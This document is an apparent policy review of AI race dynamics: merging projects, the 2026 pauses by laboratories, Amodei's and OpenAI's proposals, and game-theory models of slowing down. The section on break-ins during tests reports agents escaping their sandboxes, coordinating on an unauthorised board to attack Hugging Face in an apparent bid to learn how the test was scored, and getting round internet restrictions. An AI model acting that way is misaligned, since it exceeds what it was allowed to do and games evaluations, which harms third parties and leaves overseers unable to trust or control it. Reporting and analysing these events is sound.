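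The 2013 race model implies that the benefit of merging teams depends heavily on relations with China. With five teams, an enmity of 0.5 and no knowledge of anyone's capability, the probability of disaster is 60%. Merging four of the teams leaves two and reduces the probability to zero if enmity stays the same. If the merger turns a commercial rivalry into a national one and enmity rises to 1, the probability is 50%.

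Forethought expects a merger to make China speed up. Hendrycks and colleagues think an American project in the desert, easily visible to satellites, would invite attack. Pooling chips could still give the United States a longer lead to use for safety work. If three equal laboratories combined their computing, they could triple their largest training run. At the recent growth rate of fourfold a year, one laboratory would reach that size by itself about nine months later, which is probably too little time for safety work that takes years. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and therefore probably an agreement with China.

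A single project would probably be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer systems to protect and more government help, but it would also be a more tempting target. Forethought concludes that merging projects would be more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the most skill and would have an even stronger motive. The government could also help several companies protect themselves without merging them.

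Forethought tentatively opposes a merger, mainly because it could concentrate power, but stresses that the overall effect is very unclear. A single project would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and no commercial need to share its best models. Its leaders could more easily train a model to be secretly loyal to them. A well-designed project could include checks, but its leaders might ignore them once they had enough power.

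Aschenbrenner replies that the American military could already seize power, and that laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have prevented it. This is a good argument against leaving control to a chief executive. It is weaker once AI can replace the officers, because a model will refuse an illegal order only if its makers have trained it to. Katzke and Futerman think that designing such limits takes time and public scrutiny, and that a race leaves little of either.

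### The Manhattan Project and CERN as precedents

The Manhattan Project isolated many of its scientists, but Soviet spies still obtained the design of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949, four years after the first American test. Even with the design, the Soviet Union had to build reactors and produce plutonium. Someone who stole an AI model could use it almost immediately if they had enough chips, so a leak from an AGI project could do more damage.

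The bomb's builders also knew what they were trying to make, and a test would show whether they had succeeded. A director of an AGI project would first have to settle what counts as AGI, and people still dispute whether GPT-6 Astra does. The physicists could estimate their worst risk, which was igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that Arthur Compton, one of the bomb project's leaders, would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of this, and that calculations put the risk lower. Nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for the risk of losing control of a superintelligence.

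Money is less of an obstacle now than it was in the 1940s. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American economic output, which The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* puts at about $100 billion today. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend at least seven times that on capital projects in 2026. But a government taking over today's laboratories would have to deal with their customers and shareholders, whereas in the 1940s the government was the only customer for an atomic bomb.

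CERN is good evidence that countries can share an expensive research facility for decades. But its founding agreement excludes military work and requires it to publish its results, and its particle discoveries can't be sold. AGI would have enormous commercial and military value, so members of a joint AGI project would have much more reason to keep results to themselves.

A closer precedent for an exclusive consortium is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place. A country leading in AI would face the same demand to give up its advantage first. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues from a 2018 workshop, calls nuclear coordination an "imperfect precedent"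 but recommends studying it, especially how people intervened during crises.

Intelsat did have a commercial market, and it shows that countries will accept unequal votes in return for a useful service. But it never had to stop outsiders from competing. The Soviet Union set up its own satellite organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971, and the two operated side by side. An AGI consortium could not safely ignore a rival that might lose control of its system or use it as a weapon.

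## Attempts to slow the race, July to December 2026

After AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves) broke into real computer systems during tests, several leading American laboratories slowed parts of their own work in the second half of 2026 and asked for rules that would slow everyone. By early December the laboratories had signed a voluntary accord, proposed limits on how fast or how far AI could advance, and paused some training, though each pause applied only to the company that announced it.

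### Break-ins during tests, and faster research

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, disclosed an attack on its systems on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking ability. METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

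Other companies soon described similar, less severe cases. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that since July, Google and Meta have also described tests in which models did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden. None of these cases had serious consequences.

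Amodei thinks the damage stayed small only because the agents were not capable enough to do more. He worries that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His timeline is a personal judgement that nobody has tested. The incidents do show that developers could not reliably keep their agents inside a test.

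The other trigger was evidence that AI had begun to speed up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did between 2021 and 2025. This is a weak measure of progress, since more code does not always mean better research. Anthropic later estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. This is a better measure, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

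### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The two-week pause covered models intended for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

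OpenAI went further after 20 September, when an agent in a training run got round a restriction on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools, and resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India reported that the 20 September incident triggered the pause, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman says the company also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security.

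On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so if that model replaced it, customers waited only a few weeks longer than planned. But shelving a finished model costs more than delaying a report, and OpenAI did so while raising money from investors.

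### The employees' letter and Amodei's first essay

Employees of frontier laboratories had published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter could not bind their employers, but Amodei (2026) adopted its phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He defines pacing as building AI slowly enough for companies to make their models safe and for outside evaluators to confirm that they are safe. He does not mean that companies should stop training models.

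Amodei proposed three steps:

- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they could check its training methods as well as its finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law required it.
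- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Only the evaluators were a commitment. Anthropic promised to admit them whatever its rivals did, and has since begun working with some.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter asking for one. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers could not have studied those problems in them. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show these problems, and he believes an extra year or two of work on alignment (making models act as their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. This argument depends on laboratories using the time for safety research. If they used it to design better training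 methods, they could lose most of the benefit as soon as the pause ended.

Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Satya Nadella welcomed the essay within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed, and the Trump administration dismissed the warnings as a hoax. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown, though he said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

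Altman soon explained in Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that by pacing, OpenAI meant accepting slower progress than would otherwise be possible, but not stopping. OpenAI had begun to write a "safety case", an argument for why a training run will be safe, before reinforcement learning that it expected to make a model much more capable. Altman thought older safety frameworks had focused too much on finished models.

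### Antitrust law

A company can lawfully promise to slow down on its own, but an agreement between competitors to do so may be illegal. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed that none of them would train a stronger model before March, customers would have to wait for better products, and a court might treat the agreement as an illegal limit on competition. Good intentions are a poor defence, as an engineers' society found in 1978 when the US Supreme Court rejected its argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

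An antitrust suit has already been brought over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. Companies can lawfully reach the same decision separately, so a plaintiff generally has to show that they agreed on it. A plaintiff could cite chief executives' public endorsements of each other's essays as evidence of an agreement, though such endorsements do not necessarily amount to one. By early November, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) offered laboratories legal advice on the problem.

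Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". Altman replied that companies did not need an antitrust exemption or new legislation to start reassuring the public. Both can be right, because a company can hire auditors or write safety cases without consulting its rivals, while a shared limit on training is legally much riskier. A law that required every company to wait would avoid most of the difficulty, because each would be obeying the government rather than a competitor.

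### The White House Accord and the dialogue with China

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee compliance. The Accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

At a meeting with the administration on 3 December, the companies set deadlines, which CNA (2026) lists:

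| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for monitoring alignment and preventing models from entering computer systems unexpectedly |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

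These measures respond to the summer's break-ins, but none limits which models a company may train or how soon. If an auditor reports that a company is breaking its own standards, the company can still decide what to do about it.

The United States and China also took a first step towards cooperation in September. After Trump met Xi Jinping, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack. It does not limit either country's development of AI, and Trump had said that month that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

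### Amodei's five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, this time with an outline for legislation. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Its five principles are:

- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. It would have to disclose serious incidents, but could share sensitive details only with evaluators or regulators.
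- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they licensed, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government could block training and internal use as well as release, through a defined procedure.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit outside evaluators with employee-like access.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A much more capable new model could not help to improve its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.
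- **Pacing the frontier.** A company could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds until its safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei prefers thresholds to a cap on computing power. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he would let a qualified agency set the thresholds and proposes no values himself.

The waiting period is the most specific of the five. Amodei wants to prevent models from building their successors, one after another, without people understanding what is happening. He does not want to ban companies from using AI for routine jobs such as filtering data, which they already do. During the wait, researchers could study the new model and use it for safety work. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor (Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays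 next frontier model*).

Suppose a company develops one model at a time, and each takes T days. With a waiting period of W days, the newest model can help develop its successor for only T − W days. If T is 180 and W is 90, it can help for half the time. If AI speeds up research enough to cut T to 90, the newest model cannot help at all. The rule therefore has more effect as development gets faster. In practice, companies work on several models at once, and older models could continue to do research throughout the wait. A company might also release many small improvements, each too minor to count as a much more capable model.

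Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Amodei argues that voluntary measures are not enough, because one careless company could endanger everyone.

### What Anthropic did by itself

Anthropic adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days, during which it will not use a new frontier-advancing model to research how to make later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident or credible suspicion of one caused the delay.

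Anthropic is using the time partly to protect model weights from theft. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes restricted computing clusters for the company's most sensitive models and more than 18,000 security problems that it found and fixed in its own systems. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following, including some senior leaders of capability research. These transfers may slow the company more than the training delay does, if the staff stay in their new jobs. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Amodei calls these measures experiments, so they are not permanent commitments.

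### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. Society could raise the limit as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. They argue that even a perfectly aligned model might be beyond human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing.

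They also propose a series of capability thresholds, each of which a developer could pass only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. At the first threshold, the main condition would be that people could still monitor a model's behaviour. Developers now do this partly by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. Brockman has warned that this may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down.

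To locate the thresholds, OpenAI would use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. If a model gives the N words that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If a model gives the two words in a passage probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and has promised to publish its own results over time.

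A developer can measure perplexity without designing a new exam for each ability. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who on 22 November suggested using it, admitted that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that OpenAI calculates its scores on internal code, which outsiders cannot check. A perplexity score also does not directly measure how far a model exceeds people, which is what OpenAI wants to limit.

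The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure, but he wants the government to enforce the limits. OpenAI's proposal relies on standards that developers would agree among themselves, so it is quicker to start but more exposed to antitrust claims. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained of making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Voluntary standards would help with this only if someone could check whether laboratories were following them.

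Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same promise. OpenAI would still decide for itself whether it had kept humans in control.

### Whether anything slowed

The public saw little sign of a slowdown that autumn:

| Month | What the laboratories held back or postponed | What they released |
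|---|---|---|
| September | OpenAI's training and testing of its most capable models; GPT-6.1 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| October | Anthropic's next pretraining run, as its share prospectus disclosed | The first of four Gemini 4 models |
| November | General release of new Anthropic frontier models | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon |

The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that made the same point about OpenAI and Anthropic in early November. The new models were also better. The highest score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 53 on 7 September to 58 by the end of that month and 65 in November, though changes to the index could explain part of the rise.

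These releases are a poor test of the pauses, because a company may finish training a model months before customers can use it. Anthropic's postponed run could not have produced a model for sale in November, so any effect of the postponement should appear in 2027. OpenAI's September pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra had a more immediate effect, and the autumn's models might have been stronger without them.

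The evidence indicates that OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some of their work by weeks, but it does not show that frontier development as a whole slowed. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so customers who wanted a newer model could get one from Google.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of regulatory capture, meaning that it was using fear to obtain rules that would suit it. Critics repeated the charge after Amodei's second essay. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam argued that large laboratories can afford the lawyers to comply and would shape the rules to keep others out. He also objected that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but had not explained how to align the officials who could shut it down. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claims that many likely outside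 evaluators have financial or personal ties to Anthropic.

The details of the proposal weaken the simplest version of this charge. It would exempt smaller companies and subject Anthropic to every rule. Amodei also opposes overriding state laws and shielding companies from lawsuits, both of which a company seeking protection would normally want from a national law. But a small company that reached the frontier would then face costs its larger rivals could bear more easily. Congress could reduce the risk of bias by requiring evaluators to disclose their funding and barring those with close ties to any laboratory.

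### Delays that outsiders cannot check

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its training run or will see the new one. It still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company disclosed the delay in its prospectus, where a false statement could lead to legal trouble. The disclosure is good evidence of a postponement but does not show how much the delay cost.

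The 14-day wait is even harder to check. A method for making a model follow instructions more reliably might count as safety research but also make the model more useful, and Anthropic decides how to classify it. Embedded evaluators could examine records of how staff used a new model and ask about doubtful cases. Amodei regards such evaluators as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. They will reassure the public only if they can publish their findings without Anthropic's permission.

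### How much time the delays would buy

Other critics accept the danger but think Amodei has proposed far too little. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used a model of AI progress to estimate how much each measure would delay the automation of work:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait, required by law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
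| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

He estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. He thinks the model's figure is slightly too low. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges, and the estimate for the legal wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

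By a rougher calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström 2026), waiting 14 days for each generation of Claude would delay an AI that nobody could stop by 84 days, if that AI were six generations away and no progress occurred during the waits. Häggström compares Amodei to a driver who is near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog and offers to slow down slightly when he should stop the car. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do.

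Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits of AI. He also believes companies can build powerful AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

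The two men disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take. Waiting periods and a careful domestic law could provide a useful part of the time needed if Amodei is right that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but would provide far too little if Lifland is right that the work will take many years.

Lifland also questions thresholds that depend on a company's safety, because regulators would have to make disputed judgements while methods for assessing risk are still poor. He prefers limits on the compute that companies use for AI research, which might be easier to enforce but would also slow harmless research.

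Some members of Congress want a permanent ban instead. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control". Under a ban, officials would not have to decide how long to wait, but they would still have to decide which systems were that powerful before anyone had built them.

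### Losing ground to China

Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a legal wait delayed the automation of AI research by two months and Chinese developers were not delayed, it would use up between a sixth and a third of that lead. A five-month delay, the upper end of Lifland's estimate for office work, would use up most of a six-month lead.

The real loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy if those models improved more slowly. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports and on Chinese companies' access to foreign data centres, and supports three bills to hold China back. Mowshowitz agrees with him that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

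Export controls could also make an agreement with China harder to reach, since Beijing might see a joint slowdown as another way to preserve the American lead. Alternatively, Washington might offer to ease the controls in return for limits that both sides could verify. In June, Anthropic had suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. It said the leading laboratories would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed down. In Scientific American's coverage of the idea, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic sincerely wanted to slow down. Chinese officials would similarly doubt any American promise they could not check.

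## What recent models say about slowing down

How much a company or country would lose by slowing down depends on how its rivals respond. Economists and game theorists published several models of that response in 2025 and 2026. In some of them, self-interested rivals can hold each other to a safe pace, but in one, they will deploy a dangerous AI no matter how bad the possible disaster.

### Two companies and a rising safety threshold

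*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the total of its past speed. A safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1. A disaster can strike only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

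Each firm's profit grows at rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Development has no direct cost in the model, so the danger is the main reason to slow down. Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as the safety threshold.

What the firms do depends on λ, the hazard of racing, which is the rate at which disaster strikes above the threshold. If the hazard rises during a race, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant hazard that would reduce the value of racing by the same amount. They find three regions:

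- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing persists, and the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are possible outcomes.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium, but a race in which both firms always go at full speed is not.

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth the firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. The upper cutoff is the extra growth one firm gets from its own speed when its rival races anyway. If the danger exceeds the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

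In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, between the two. For each unit of current profit, pacing together is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing together about 0.34, so both would rather pace. But a firm slightly in the lead would get 0.3396 if it slowed down until a racing rival caught up, and 0.3448 if it raced from the start. It therefore slows down only if it expects its rival to do the same. The firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either one stops pacing.

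Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If the hazard is constant and g rises to 0.8, the cutoffs in the example fall to 0.2 and 0.4. Pacing is harder if the frontier is already far above the threshold. Safety would then need a long pause to catch up, and the firms' existing models would remain dangerous throughout, so the leader may prefer to keep going. An agreement is therefore easier to reach early.

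Hidden capabilities make restraint harder because a firm can break an agreement before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between developing a model and deploying it, and the rival first sees the model when it is deployed. A firm that races in secret for that long builds a lead of (1 − g)L, which its rival cannot erase by racing afterwards. In the middle region, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough, and the lag must be shorter when firms see less danger in racing. With the example's other values, the paper's formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.61 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.9, but only about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6.

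The paper suggests that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by revealing internal progress before release. They would have to tell rivals or the public how capable a company's unreleased models are, as well as how safe. Public knowledge could make the race in the 2013 model more dangerous, but teams in that model could not later punish a rival for speeding up.

### The prize and the hazard externality

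Laboratories may race because the first to arrive wins customers, or because each bears only part of the risk it creates. Gan tries to separate these two causes with a model of a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three laboratories chooses what share of its compute to devote to capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three stand to gain.

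Safety knowledge builds up with time and reduces the danger at every later stage. A slower laboratory therefore reaches each stage better prepared, but also spends longer there. Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay the "value of a month". A laboratory accepts the delay if this value is above a certain hurdle:

- Under a common rule for all laboratories, the hurdle is r.
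- For a racing laboratory, it is N·r + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of laboratories and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures their impatience. The prize for commercial leadership is a share π of everything the laboratories could gain, and κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning it. Impatience counts N times for a racing laboratory because of the hazard externality, meaning that the laboratory gets the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival but bears only one Nth of the added hazard. The last term comes from the prize, and a common rule removes it because no laboratory gains a head start when all of them move together.

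With Gan's values (N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5), the hurdle is 0.25% a month under a common rule and 8.25% in a race. The prize accounts for 7.5 points of the racing hurdle. The model then gives these outcomes:

| Scenario | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
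| Arriving early does not help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

If the rule also made every laboratory spend 25% of its compute on safety, the probability of catastrophe would fall further, to 4.1%.

Racing is riskier than the common rule, and the prize's share of the extra risk depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the prize first eliminates 91% of the extra risk, while removing it after the hazard externality eliminates 39%. The average is 65%. The two causes reinforce each other, because a laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates responds more strongly to the prize.

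These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters based them on judgement. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their compute on capability research, and chose the value of κ that produces this result. The model therefore shows that if laboratories go that fast despite so much danger, impatience and the hazard externality are too weak to explain it. It does not independently show that the prize drives the race. When Gan lowers the probability of catastrophe in a race to 25%, the prize's average share falls to 44%.

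The model cannot be fitted if that probability is below about 11.8%, because impatience and the hazard externality would then push research above 50% even with no prize for speed. This is a serious limitation, because surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5% to 10%. Gan replies that the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than general estimates, which include slower and safer futures.

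No value of κ fits a takeoff shorter than about 13 months either. A shorter takeoff concentrates the danger in fewer months, so a laboratory can reduce its exposure by hurrying through them. Laboratories still race in these cases. With κ kept at 0.075, those facing a takeoff of nine or 12 months put 95% of their compute into capability research, the most the model allows.

The 69-month figure rests on another doubtful assumption, that compute doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do. Compute would then grow almost 2,900-fold over that period, which lets the laboratories finish while spending only 0.06% of it on capability research. Investors might not pay for so many chips if the models hardly improved.

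The benefit of any delay depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger. In the baseline case, a year of research cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two thirds. If the research achieved nothing, waiting would only prolong the danger, and even a rule shared by all the laboratories would not slow them down. Amodei and Lifland disagree about how quickly safety research works.

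### One firm's restraint, full openness and the Accord

Gan finds that one laboratory slowing down alone reduces risk much less than a common rule would. If it cuts capability research to 0.06% of its compute, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, because they are still competing with each other. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement under the common rule. Anthropic's six-week postponement is a far smaller sacrifice. Having two competing laboratories instead of three helps slightly more, lowering the probability to 53%. With four, it is 81%.

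If every laboratory published all its capability findings immediately, the laboratories would slow down as much as they would under a common rule. None could get ahead, so working faster would not help any of them win the prize. Each laboratory's research would also advance all the others and add to the danger they share, so each would have reason to take the whole danger into account.

Openness in practice is much weaker than in Gan's model. Companies usually publish late and keep some research private, which restores part of the advantage of being first. Foreign rivals can also use what companies publish. Gan's model leaves out these rivals and people who might misuse a published AI model. Its result is therefore a poor argument for releasing today's strongest AI models, but it helps explain why secrecy encourages racing.

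The White House Accord audits safety but leaves each company free to choose its speed, so in the model the companies race as before. The audits could still reduce risk by making companies devote more compute to safety. If each company raised the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. It would fall further if the companies did not put all their remaining compute into capability research.

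The companies also speed up if audits make safety research more productive. A 25% improvement would lower the risk to 63% at the old speed, but because the companies speed up, the risk falls only to 66%. Trager, Bova and their colleagues described this risk compensation, though here most of the safety benefit remains. Gan does not model how well the audits would work.

### Two states and a shared catastrophe

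People often describe the rivalry between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. A LessWrong post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, disputes this, and Katzke and Futerman describe the rivalry as a trust dilemma instead.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, an American policy institute, models a race between two equal players. According to Tan's summary, it finds that cooperation becomes stable once the cost of misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Another RAND publication, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), similarly finds that cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

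Tan reaches the opposite conclusion by starting later, when the race is under way and a state must decide whether to deploy its AGI before its rival does. Deployment costs I. The AGI is safe with probability p and is then worth V, of which the loser receives a share S. If it is unsafe, both states lose D. Their expected payoffs are:

- Deploying first: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I
- Letting the rival deploy first: SpV − (1 − p)D

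The expected loss, (1 − p)D, is the same in both cases, so it cancels out when a state compares them. A state prefers to go first whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)p), however large D is.

For example, suppose p is 0.8, I is 10, D is 100 and S is 0. A state then wants to deploy first if V is above 12.5, but it expects an overall gain only if V is above 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". At V = 30, deploying first is worth −6 and letting the rival do so is worth −20. If D rises to 1,000, the region's upper limit rises to 262.5 and its lower limit stays at 12.5.

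The cancellation assumes that the rival will deploy an equally dangerous AGI if the state does not. If both waited, neither would suffer the loss, and in this example waiting would be better than −6. Tan's result is therefore strongest in the last stage of a race, when a state believes its rival is about to deploy. It does not rule out an agreement to stop earlier.

A state that considers itself more careful than its rival has an even stronger reason to hurry. In the example, if it thinks its own AGI is five percentage points more likely to be safe, it gains another 5 by going first, because that prevents the rival's riskier deployment. This gain rises with D, so the people most worried about catastrophe may be the most eager to win. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reasoned similarly.

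Tan proposes requiring whoever deploys first to put up a deposit, which they would lose if they skipped an independent safety certificate. To remove the suicide region completely, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe, which no company or government could afford. The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, giving the loser 40% would make states wait until deployment was worthwhile for them jointly.

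### How bad a catastrophe must be to stop a race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that can each pause or race. A state that pauses takes full precautions, so its safety level, s, is 1. Racing lowers s to 0.85, which means that if a racing state wins, its superintelligence has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the winner's superintelligence is safe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If it causes a catastrophe, both states suffer a harm of C.

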